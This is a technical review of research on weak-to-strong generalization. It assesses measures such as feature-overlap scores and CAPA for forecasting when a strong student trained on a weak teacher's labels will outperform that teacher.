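They simulated two students with the same kind of teacher, which had 50 true labels and 239 features. In the teacher, the feature that determines the label had only about 1% more variance than the unfavored features. One student had 2,500 features, and the relevant one had about 26 times the variance of the unfavored ones. Its threshold is u = 1, and the theorem covers values up to 1.2, or about 110 weak labels. The other student had 353 features, and the relevant one had only about 1.6 times the variance of the unfavored ones. Its threshold is u = 1.7, above the range the theorem covers, so this student should fail throughout that range.

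The simulations were consistent with these predictions, although accuracy rose gradually with more weak labels rather than jumping from 50% to 100%. Wu and Sahai say sharp transitions don't appear in practice because the theorem describes the limit of very large samples and because real labels seldom depend on a single direction of the features. They also expect some students to imitate the teacher if the direction the teacher wrongly relies on has moderately high variance in the student's features.

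In some settings, a student trained directly on the teacher's n true labels would do no better than guessing, so many very poor labels can be more useful than a few correct ones. The teacher's accuracy is close to 50% whether the student succeeds or fails, so a forecast has to take the student's features into account.

However, the measure based on P_s(I − P_w) might not detect the difference either. In the range covered by Wu and Sahai's theorem, principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, cannot recover the favored directions from the available examples. Xue and colleagues' method starts by selecting high-variance directions, so it could miss the directions responsible for the gain.

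### Three experiments

To compute the measure for real models, Xue and colleagues had to approximate the principal representations. They kept only directions whose variance was at least α times the largest variance, and they represented all sources of regularization, including early stopping, with a single number, β. Every teacher in an experiment shared the same α and β, and the student had its own, so there were four settings to choose.

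| Student | Teachers | Datasets | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 two-layer transformers | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Justice, Commonsense | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA | Whole model |

The first experiment used the same molecular tasks as Charikar and colleagues. The teachers had widths of 64, 128 or 256 and were pretrained for 1 to 50 epochs. The second experiment used models that convert text into vectors, and its tasks were yes-or-no questions about basic moral concepts. NV-Embed-v2 topped a leading ranking of such models at the time.

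The third experiment followed the procedure that Burns and colleagues used for language tasks. The largest teacher had 774 million parameters. Fine-tuning changes all of Qwen-7B's weights, so the model has no fixed features to put into the formula. Xue and colleagues instead used activations from the pretrained models, scaled separately for each layer. Using only the last layer gave worse results. Because the activation vectors were so long, they kept the coordinates with the highest variance instead of running a principal component analysis.

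For each teacher, they trained a student on its labels and measured the student's error against the true labels. On all eight datasets, they report a strong rank correlation between this error and the measure. The Qwen-7B result is notable because the theorem covers neither classification nor full fine-tuning.

The measure also captured differences between teachers that their size did not. In the molecular experiment, a teacher of width 64 could produce a better student than one of width 128, probably because it had more pretraining. Ranking teachers by width had worked well in Charikar and colleagues' experiment on the same tasks, but those teachers all had the same amount of pretraining.

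In the Qwen experiment, Xue and colleagues looked separately at the smaller teachers, those with activation vectors of up to 8,000 numbers (10,000 for SciQ). Among these, the measure still correlated well with the student's error, but neither the length of the vector nor the number of principal dimensions did.

The number of teachers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 150 molecular teachers are combinations of three widths and 50 lengths of pretraining, so many of them are nearly the same model. The embedding teachers are more varied, but they range so widely, from a model that averages word vectors to recent transformers, that many reasonable scores would put them in roughly the right order.

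### How much the settings matter

In the Qwen experiment, Xue and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset and reported the best result. They tried two values of α and seven values of each β, or 98 combinations. To know which was best, they needed the true errors of 28 trained students. A developer without labels couldn't make that choice, so the reported correlations are higher than the developer should expect.

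Even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 across all three datasets. That is a cautious estimate of what a developer would get from untuned settings. If the measure and the error roughly followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.6 would mean that the teacher with the better value produces the better student in about 71% of pairs. But with only 28 teachers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

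Tuning is less of a concern in the molecular experiment, where all four settings were 0.1 on every dataset. In the embedding experiment, both datasets used the same values, but β was 0.01 for the student and 0.0001 for the teachers. When Xue and colleagues varied these settings, most combinations gave a clearly positive correlation, and some gave a noticeably lower one.

### Does the measure beat the teacher's accuracy?

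The teacher's accuracy is the natural baseline, since good teachers usually produce good students, but Xue and colleagues compared their measure only with the size and dimension of the models. A developer could easily estimate the teacher's accuracy in their setup, because the teacher trains on true labels from the same task and a few hundred of them would be enough for a test.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the measure and the teacher's accuracy to be related. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its operator norm, and P_s and I − P_w are both symmetric, so

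‖P_s(I − P_w)‖op = ‖(I − P_w)P_s‖op

When P_s and P_w are exact projections and the labels have an average square of 1, the square of the right-hand side is the largest error the teacher could have on any task that the student's principal representations can express. In the overfitting example with η = 0.6, the student has only one principal feature, so the actual task is this worst case. The measure is 0.63, and its square, 0.40, equals the teacher's error.

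When the student has more than one principal feature, the two can disagree. The following invented example has three directions, and the truth is (1, 0, 0). The student can express the first two directions, and each teacher can express any combination of two vectors. There are no penalties.

| Teacher | What it can express | Teacher's error | Student's error | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.77, 0, 0.63) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
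| B | (0.77, 0.63, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Teachers A and B are equally accurate, but part of A's error lies along the third direction. The student can't express that part, so A produces the better student. The measure correctly ranks A above B, which accuracy alone can't do. Teacher C and its student are both perfect, but the measure gives C the worst possible value because C can't express the second direction, which is irrelevant to this task. Ranking the teachers by accuracy and using the measure to break ties would put all three in the right order.

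The data from the three experiments could show whether the measure adds information about real models, which is still an open question. If it does, then among teachers of similar accuracy, those with a lower value should produce better students. If they don't, a developer who can test the teachers has no reason to compute the measure, though it could still be useful when the new inputs differ so much from the labeled ones that the teachers' measured accuracy is no longer reliable.

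### Final error and gain

In their plain-language conference summary, Xue and colleagues write that their quantity determines how much performance gain is possible. That claim is stronger than the experiments support, because the experiments measured the student's final error, and the theorem concerns the student's distance from its ceiling.

The difference is clearest when the same model is both teacher and student. With exact projections, P_s(I − P_w) is zero, so the measure takes its best possible value. The student reaches its ceiling, but the teacher had already reached it, so the gain is zero.

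Changing η in the overfitting example shows the same problem in a less extreme form:

| η | Measure | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | PGR (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The measure ranks these teachers correctly by the student's error and by PGR, but the teacher it ranks highest produces the smallest gain. The measure therefore doesn't show whether weak-to-strong training is worthwhile.

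Xue and colleagues did not test whether the measure can be used to choose between students or between tasks. Comparing students would require choosing an α and a β for each one without labels. If the weak supervisor is a person, there are no activations to compute P_w from.

### Other label-free measures

Many other label-free measures describe a single model's features. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) divides them into three families, which measure how variance is spread across directions, how pairs of examples relate to each other, and the geometry of the surface the features lie on. The study found that their reliability depends on the model's architecture and training objective, and it recommends using them with caution.

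Like probe accuracy, such a score is limited when computed on the student, because it is the same for every teacher. A developer could instead compute it on each teacher to look for good ones. But candidate teachers often differ in architecture and training objective, as the 28 in the Qwen experiment did, and these differences affect how reliable the scores are.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compare two models directly. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, is based on how much the models' mistakes overlap, so it requires true labels. They found that complementary knowledge between teacher and student plays a crucial role in weak-to-strong gains. This is compatible with the results of Xue and colleagues, whose measure is best when the teacher can express everything the student can, because a teacher that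 lacks some of the student's knowledge can leave more room for a gain and still produce a less accurate student.

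## Do larger gains come from teachers that resemble the student or differ from it?

Xue and colleagues' measure favors teachers that cover what the student can express, but Goel and colleagues found larger gains when teacher and student differed. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong and colleagues likewise prove that a student gains more when its features have less in common with its teacher's.

Whether a similar or a different teacher produces larger gains depends largely on why the teacher makes errors. If the teacher is wrong because its own training labels were noisy, a student with different features filters out much of the noise. If the teacher is wrong because its features can't express part of the answer, that part is missing from the weak labels, so the student can't learn it from them.

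### Errors from noisy training labels

Dong and colleagues study linear heads fitted to frozen features by least squares. The teacher trains on n labels, each equal to the correct answer plus random noise with variance σ². It then labels N new inputs, and the student trains on those labels. Both models' features can express the correct answers almost exactly, so nearly all of the teacher's error comes from the noise.

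A model's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions its features occupy, written d_s for the student and d_w for the teacher. The correlation dimension, d_sw, measures how much the spaces spanned by these two sets of directions overlap. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the spaces, so it ranges from 0, if they are perpendicular, to the smaller of d_s and d_w, if one contains the other.

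When n is much larger than d_w, the teacher's variance (the part of its error that comes from noise) is about σ²d_w/n. The student's variance is about:

σ² [d_sw/n + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)/n]

The first term is noise in the directions the models share. The student's features can express this part of the teacher's error, so the student learns it along with the truth, and more weak labels don't reduce it. The second term is noise in directions only the teacher has. These errors are unrelated to the student's features, so they act like random mistakes and average out as N grows.

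Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand from a photo. A teacher might rely on the car's overall design and a student on its logo. Noise in the teacher's training labels distorts what it learns about designs, but the resulting mistakes are mostly unrelated to logos.

Suppose d_s = 10, d_w = 50, n = 500 and N = 5,000. The variances, as multiples of σ², are:

| Overlap (d_sw) | Teacher's variance | Student's variance |
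|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02016 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0022 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

For normally distributed features, the exact formula divides by n − d_w − 1 instead of n, which raises every figure here by 11%. The last row is a limiting case, because if both models could express the truth exactly, the truth would be a shared direction and the overlap would be at least 1.

Even at the maximum overlap of 10, the student has only a fifth of its teacher's variance, because it keeps the noise in fewer directions. But a strong model trained directly on the teacher's 500 true labels would have a variance of about 10/500, or 0.02, so at full overlap using the teacher has no advantage over direct training. At an overlap of 1, the weak-to-strong student has about a ninth of the directly trained model's variance.

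When both models' features are nearly perfect, Dong and colleagues' lower bound on PGR is 1 − d_sw/d_w − (d_s/N)(1 − d_sw/d_w). In the example, the bound is 0.80 at an overlap of 10 and 0.98 at an overlap of 1. Imperfect features lower the bound, especially when n is large, because the noise shrinks as n grows but the error from the features does not. If the best head on the teacher's features has an error of 1% of σ², the bound falls by 0.10. Giving the teacher more true labels can therefore improve the student while reducing PGR.

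*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) extends the theory in *Discrepancies are Virtue* from ordinary noise to misleading cues, such as a background that usually matches the object in a picture. If the cue misleads equally often in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels, the gain again increases as the teacher's and student's features become less similar.

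### Does feature overlap predict PGR in experiments?

Dong and colleagues first simulated the theory with d_s = 100, d_w = 200 and overlaps of 10, 50 and 90. PGR rose as the overlap fell. At an overlap of 90, the student beat its teacher but not the strong model trained directly on true labels. When they reduced the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0004, which is about the size of the error from imperfect features, the student could fail to beat its teacher.

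The simulations are a good check on how noise passes from teacher to student, but they barely test whether either model learns the task. With the settings Dong and colleagues describe, the correct answers have a variance of only about 0.0003, so even a model that always output zero would have an error that small.

They then trained linear probes on frozen features from real models to estimate people's ages from photos in UTKFace. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32 and the teachers were five ResNet image models. They measured intrinsic dimension as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the features' variance. PGR tended to be higher when the teacher's intrinsic dimension was larger than the student's, and when overlap was lower, meaning that d_sw was a smaller fraction of d_w. Lower overlap also went with higher PGR on ColoredMNIST, a digit-classification task, and on SST-2, a film-review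 dataset, where they fine-tuned whole language models with Electra as the student and four BERT models as teachers.

This is weak evidence about overlap because of how they estimated it. The two models' feature vectors have no coordinates in common and often differ in length, so Dong and colleagues used a random matrix to map one space onto the other. The result is close to what two unrelated spaces of the same sizes would share by chance. For UTKFace, that is d_s × d_w divided by the length of the shorter feature vector:

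| Teacher | Feature length | d_w | Reported d_sw | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

CLIP has an intrinsic dimension of 443 and a feature length of 768. The ratio d_sw/d_w is therefore about 0.87 for both small ResNets and 0.58 for all three large ones, whatever their features represent, so the experiment in effect compares small teachers with large ones. The estimates also fall within 10% of a chance formula's values for ColoredMNIST and within about 35% for SST-2.

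A better estimate would compare the two models' features on the same inputs. In Dong and colleagues' theory, d_sw equals the sum of squared canonical correlations, which measure how strongly weighted sums of one model's features can correlate with weighted sums of the other's. A developer could compute these correlations without labels, but would need many more inputs than feature directions.

The experiments with added noise are more convincing. Dong and colleagues added random errors to the ages in UTKFace and flipped some of the labels in the other two datasets. On all three, PGR rose with the amount of noise, as expected if students gain by filtering out noise.

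### Models that make different mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared models by their answers instead of their features. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes agree 82% of the time, while two with 60% accuracy agree 52% of the time. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

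CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both of these pairs agreed on 82% of questions, CAPA would be 0 for the accurate pair and 0.625 for the other.

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each answer is sampled from that model's output probabilities, so it can be computed without true labels. Chance agreement requires labels because it depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer, but a few hundred labeled examples would be enough to estimate these two averages reasonably well.

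Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before each weak-to-strong run, they used CAPA to measure the similarity between the teacher and the student, whose only modification at that point was an added classification head. Lower similarity was associated with greater improvement, with a correlation of −0.85.

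That figure overstates how well CAPA forecasts the gain over the teacher, because Goel and colleagues measured improvement over the student's own starting accuracy. On average, students started at 75.1%, teachers scored 79.2% and trained students reached 82.5%. More than half of the 7.4-point improvement only brought the student level with its teacher. A teacher that is much more accurate than the untrained student will tend to disagree with it more, so CAPA will tend to correlate with that part of the improvement.

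After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and untrained student, the correlation between CAPA and gain was −0.35, which means CAPA accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. This correlation is more useful for forecasting the gain over the teacher. Gain over the teacher and gain over the untrained student differ by exactly that gap, so both give the same correlation once a linear analysis removes the gap's effect, as long as all the accuracies come from the same test questions.

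Even this may be optimistic, because CAPA varied mostly between tasks and only slightly between model pairs on the same task. The 180 runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations, and with so few, a correlation of 0.35 could easily arise by chance. The small variation between pairs also means that the experiment provides little evidence about which teacher to choose for a given task. Goel and colleagues also dropped some weaker teachers whose labels had made students worse on certain tasks, so we can't tell whether CAPA would have predicted those failures.

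Goel and colleagues also compared the weak-to-strong students' correct answers on test questions with those of a strong model trained on true labels. When the teacher was wrong and the comparison model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. When the teacher was right and the comparison model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. When both were wrong, the student was right only about 10% of the time, which they attribute to random differences between training runs.

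The 42.2% figure suggests that students learned things from their teachers that training on true labels had not brought out. A teacher can thus differ usefully from its student by making mistakes that the student avoids or by having information that the student lacks, and CAPA doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Examples that contain both easy and hard patterns

The data also affects how much a student can learn from a teacher with different abilities. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide examples by the patterns they contain. Both models can use an easy pattern, but only the strong model can use a hard one. In a film review, the easy pattern might be the word "wonderful" and the hard one a passage that implies praise without stating it. The overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns. (It is unrelated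 to the overlap between feature spaces.)

When an example contains both patterns, the teacher can label it correctly by using the easy one. The student learns that the hard pattern also goes with that label, and can then apply it to examples without the easy pattern. The student can't learn the hard pattern from examples that contain only that pattern, because the teacher's labels for them are mostly guesses. Examples with only the easy pattern have good labels but don't contain the hard one.

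Examples aren't labeled by pattern, so Shin and colleagues designed an algorithm to find those that contain both the easy and the hard pattern. It first ranks the examples by the teacher's confidence, finds a point where the scores shift, and treats examples below that point as hard-only. For each remaining example, it computes the inner product of that example's features with those of every hard-only example and keeps the largest absolute value. A high value suggests that the example also contains the hard pattern, and a shift in these values sets the threshold. The algorithm uses no true labels beyond those used to train the teacher.

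Shin and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. On each of 19 datasets, they fixed the number of training examples and varied the share that their algorithm had marked as containing both easy and hard patterns. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets it approached the strong ceiling, but on others it stayed near or below the teacher's accuracy. The researchers attribute the poor results to too few examples with both patterns or to errors in detecting them. In their simulations, wrongly including hard-only examples seriously hurt performance, while including easy-only examples had little effect until they made up about 30% of the selection.

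The students' gains on real data may have come from more accurate labels rather than from examples that contain a hard pattern. The algorithm selects only examples on which the teacher is confident, and the teacher's labels are probably more accurate there. The simulations separate the two explanations, because adding correctly labeled easy-only examples didn't help students with hard-only ones. Repeating that comparison on the language datasets, with the teacher's confidence held equal, would show whether the second step of the algorithm matters in practice.

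Shin and colleagues also used the algorithm to choose where to collect data. They created two sources from each dataset, one with 90% of its examples of the detected type and one with 10%. A selection rule that gradually favored the better source produced more accurate students than random sampling on some datasets, including Amazon Polarity and DREAM, but not on all of them.

Overlap density could be used to forecast gains across tasks, since the share of examples detected as overlapping ranged from 77% in Amazon Polarity to 13% in PAWS, a paraphrase recognition task. Shin and colleagues didn't correlate these shares with the gains. EleutherAI used the same two models on many of the same datasets, so its results could provide a first test.

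### Combining coverage and difference

Li and Cai's split of a linear student's error, into the ceiling's error and the teacher's error that the student keeps, makes it possible to combine the results of Xue and of Dong and their colleagues. Suppose that the student projects the weak labels exactly onto its features, that the teacher is a least-squares fit to n noisy labels and that weak labels are unlimited. For large n, this gives:

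student's error ≈ ceiling's error + ‖P_s(I − P_w)f‖² + σ²d_sw/n

Here f denotes the true answers, and P_s and P_w are exact projections onto the student's and teacher's features, respectively. The second term is Xue and colleagues' prediction gap, which shrinks as the teacher covers more of what the student can represent. The third term is the noise the student inherits, which shrinks as the two models' features become less alike. Xue and colleagues assume enough data for the third term to vanish, while Dong and colleagues assume features good enough for the second to be negligible.

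In this invented example, both teachers have 50 directions and 500 true labels. The student has 10 directions, which can express the truth exactly. The truth has a variance of 1. Teacher A has all 10 of the student's directions. Teacher B has only three of them, which contain 96% of the truth's variance, and its other directions are perpendicular to the student's.

| Noise variance (σ²) | Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | PGR (squared error) |
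|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| 1 | B | 0.140 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.80 |
| 4 | B | 0.440 | 0.064 | 0.376 | 0.85 |

With little noise, teacher A produces the better student and the higher PGR, but teacher B produces the larger gain, partly because B is less accurate to begin with. With more noise, B does better on all three measures, although it is still the less accurate teacher. Some of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing final error with gain. The rest comes from the cause of the teacher's errors, since with enough noise a teacher that differs from the student also gives the student a lower final error.

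Several theories of other kinds of student draw a similar distinction. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) concerns models that apply ridge regression to randomly generated features. If variance dominates the teacher's error, a suitable student can always improve the rate at which error falls with more data. Otherwise, it can do so only under further conditions.

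*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes students that stop training early. They can improve greatly on a teacher that has the capacity to learn every component of the task. If even one component is beyond the teacher's capacity, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor. Wu and colleagues likewise find that a teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform.

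### Recognizing the noise case in advance

One way to check for noise before training the student is to train two copies of the teacher on separate halves of the true labels and compare their outputs on unlabeled inputs. The noise in the labels differs between the halves, so it makes the copies' outputs differ. Errors caused by missing features are nearly the same in both copies, so they largely cancel out in the comparison.

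For linear teachers, the average squared difference between the copies is about twice the variance of one copy. With σ² = 1, copies of teacher A or B trained on 250 labels each would have a variance of about 0.2 and an average squared difference of about 0.4. Variance is roughly proportional to 1/n, so a teacher trained on all 500 labels would have a variance of about 0.1. Copies of a fine-tuned network can also differ because of random choices during training, so the developer should make those choices the same for both copies.

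Comparing this variance with the teacher's error on held-out true labels shows how much of the error is due to noise. The held-out labels are also noisy, which adds σ² to the measured error. The developer can estimate σ² by having some examples independently labeled twice, then subtract it from the measured error.

If most of the teacher's error is variance, the developer has reason to prefer a teacher whose features overlap less with the student's, and can estimate that overlap without labels. If copies of the teacher agree but are often wrong, the teacher probably can't represent part of the task, and a teacher with better coverage is the safer choice. The second case is harder to recognize because the developer needs true labels to tell whether copies that agree are right or making the same mistakes.

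## What do frozen-feature forecasts miss when the whole model is trained?

Most forecasts so far treat the student as a linear head on fixed features. Developers usually fine-tune the whole network, which can change the features. The forecasts still apply if fine-tuning changes the network so little that it acts like a linear model. This is often true when the labels are correct, but it is less likely to hold when the teacher makes mistakes. The gain also depends on the training time, the loss and the data, so the same two pretrained models can produce very different PGRs.

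### When fine-tuning acts like a linear model

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behavior by two conditions. Each update changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts, and the gradients stay close to their values before training. The trained network is then approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

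where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and θ the trained ones. This is a linear model whose features are the gradients, one for each trainable weight. Their inner products form the neural tangent kernel, which can replace K in the earlier ridge formulas. A linear head on frozen activations is the special case in which only the head's weights change.

The argument for kernel behavior is that a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment. Malladi and colleagues formalize this for fill-in-the-blank tasks, such as adding "It was ___" to a review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A very wide model that already solves the task this way has almost no error to correct, so its features barely change. In experiments on 14 language tasks, the kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt. The argument doesn't cover a new, randomly initialized head, because its answers start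 out wrong however good the pretrained model is.

Later work partly supports the assumption that the kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the change in the kernel shrinks as one over the square root of the network's width. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but stays nearly proportional to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

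Even with a cosine that high, the kernel can change in a way that matters for weak-to-strong training. Suppose the kernel has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, and fine-tuning raises the second to 1. The cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.996. But with a ridge penalty of 1, the student now fits 50% of the labels' component along the second direction, up from 9%. If the teacher's errors lie along that direction, the student keeps half of them instead of dropping most.

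Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty λ that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. For squared loss, they prove that after training for time t the weights have moved by at most a constant times

(initial error on the training labels) × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without the penalty, the limit grows in proportion to t, but too strong a penalty hurts performance. Where the linear approximation holds, the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue, is used to predict the results of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

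Neither group considers weak labels, but both arguments depend on how far the model's initial answers are from the labels. With cross-entropy on a yes-or-no question, the gradient with respect to the model's log odds of "yes" is its predicted probability of "yes" minus the label. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01 for a correct label and 0.99 for a wrong one. The teacher's mistakes therefore push the student away from its pretrained state more strongly when the student already knows the task well.

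The linear approximation may still be good enough for ranking teachers, since Xue and colleagues' measure tracked the error of a fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B. It is less useful for predicting how much of the performance gap a student will recover.

### How training choices change the gain

A student that trains for too long on weak labels can pick up more of its teacher's errors, so the gain can depend on stopping early. Burns and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they checked their reward models against true labels during training. The student's accuracy typically rose throughout when it was close to its teacher in size, but when the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once. The student was learning its teacher's patterns of error, rather than memorizing particular examples as in ordinary overfitting.

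To measure this effect, the researchers picked the training step with the best accuracy on true labels. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on language tasks, compared with the end of training. On the language tasks, picking the step by agreement with weak labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than picking it by true labels, so a developer without true labels could get only about a third of the improvement. These figures slightly overstate the gains from using true labels, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

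Changing the loss had a larger effect. The confidence loss trains the student partly on the weak label and partly on its own current answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 but the student's answer rounds to yes. With equal weight on both, the target becomes 0.65, so training favors the student's answer over the teacher's.

This loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student, mainly by making students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes. For wide gaps, it also cut the advantage of early stopping on true labels rather than weak ones from 15 points to about 5. But it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it could hurt performance when teacher and student were close in size.

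Training two models of intermediate size in sequence before the final student raised PGR on chess, but gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. For the largest students, putting five weakly labeled examples in the prompt, without any training, worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better on seven language tasks.

A score computed from the two pretrained models is the same for all of these methods. It could still rank tasks or teachers correctly for one method, but a developer can't use it to predict a PGR value without results from earlier runs that used the same loss and stopping rule.

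According to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), most newer methods for training reasoning models still train the student to match a distribution that the teacher defines, so the student scores best by matching the weak model or a target derived from it. The paper's method instead rescales the student's updates using how a weak model changed during its own training.

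### Regularization and easy skills

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three ways a student can beat its teacher. In the first, both fit ridge regressions to the same features, so a difference in representations can't explain the gain. A student with a suitable ridge penalty can often beat a teacher whose penalty is below the best value, but no student penalty helps if the teacher's is at or above that value.

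For example, suppose the true weights have a squared length of 1, the label noise has a variance of 1, and the teacher is trained on four labels per feature with no penalty. The teacher's error is then 0.33. A student with unlimited weak labels learns a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights, and shrinking them by a quarter lowers the error to 0.25. With the best penalty, the teacher's error would have been about 0.24, and further shrinking by the student could only have increased it.

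A developer can check for this before training the student by trying several penalty strengths on the teacher and testing each version on held-out true labels. If a stronger penalty improves the teacher, part of any weak-to-strong gain would come only from correcting the teacher's poor tuning.

In the second mechanism, pretraining has stretched the student's features along one direction, so the ridge penalty suppresses that direction less than others. The student's error falls by an amount proportional to ζ², where ζ is the cosine between this direction and the true one. If ζ is high enough, the student can beat even the best-tuned teacher. Estimating ζ requires true labels, and kernel alignment measures much the same thing.

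Only the third mechanism involves changing features. The answer is the sum of an easy component and a hard one, each depending on a different direction in the input. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in a new language, which requires easy vocabulary specific to that language and harder logical reasoning that is useful in any language. After one gradient step, the teacher has learned only the easy direction. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining and learns the easy one from a single step on the teacher's labels.

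Weak-to-strong generalization depends on how strongly the student represents the hard component before training. A developer could measure this with a probe, but would need true labels for questions that test that component. A score on the student's frozen features would miss its alignment with the easy direction, because that alignment comes from training. The proof covers a single training step, and Moniri and Hassani warn that training for too long could make the student forget the hard direction.

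### How many weak labels?

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows a nonlinear student through many training steps. The data contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. A hard signal can appear as a pattern or its negative, and both indicate the same label. A linear teacher's responses to the two cancel out, so it does no better than chance on examples that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can learn separate filters for the pattern and its negative. As in Shin and colleagues' account, it learns the hard signals from examples that also contain an easy signal, because the teacher labels those examples correctly.

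When weak labels are scarce, the student memorizes the noise in its training examples. Whether it still learns the hard signals depends on

R = n p² h⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of examples with both kinds of signal, h the strength of the hard signal, σ² the noise variance and d the number of input dimensions. If R is above a certain constant, the student's error can be far below its teacher's. If R is below another constant, the student keeps making errors on the hard-only examples. The theorem doesn't give the constants.

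When weak labels are plentiful, the student learns both signals before it memorizes much noise. At that stage it answers correctly even on training examples that its teacher mislabeled. These examples then dominate the remaining loss, and fitting them can make the student unlearn the hard signals. Oh and colleagues proved the early success; they observed the later decline but did not prove it.

They simulated three sizes of training set with the same teacher, which was 85.1% accurate. The values of R below follow from their settings.

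| Weak labels | R | Student's accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect early on, then falls |

The next experiment used pairs of handwritten digit images, with the digits 4 to 9 dimmed to make them hard and noise added around the edges. The student's average gain over its teacher was −1.4 points with 500 weak labels, 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. This rise and fall fits the theory, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across five runs, so the decline is uncertain.

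Before training, a developer knows n and might estimate p with Shin and colleagues' detection algorithm, but the strengths of the signal and the noise have no obvious counterpart in a language model. The student's initial features don't help, because Oh and colleagues start the student from small random weights with no pretraining.

### Pretraining as the source of the gain

In their May 2026 paper on pretraining, Yao and colleagues assume that the true answer depends nonlinearly on the input's component along one direction. They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most, and the student starts from that direction. Success depends on ρ, the cosine of the angle between this starting direction and the one that determines the true answer.

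A student that starts from random weights learns nothing useful, even from true labels, because the functions studied give almost no signal until the weights are close to the right direction. If the student starts close enough, training on weak labels moves it closer to the true direction until the teacher's bias stops the improvement. For three example functions, the proof guarantees this only for starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, but in simulations a start about 50 degrees away could be close enough.

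Measuring ρ requires true labels. A linear probe is the natural substitute, consistent with the reported correlation between probe accuracy and student accuracy across pretraining snapshots. But those students trained only a linear head, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the theory in which the student's internal weights change. The teacher's bias also matters, and estimating it requires true labels too. In simulations with 2,000 training steps, the error of students with a good start fell below the teacher's and then drifted back toward it, so a forecast would need a stopping time even if ρ were known precisely.

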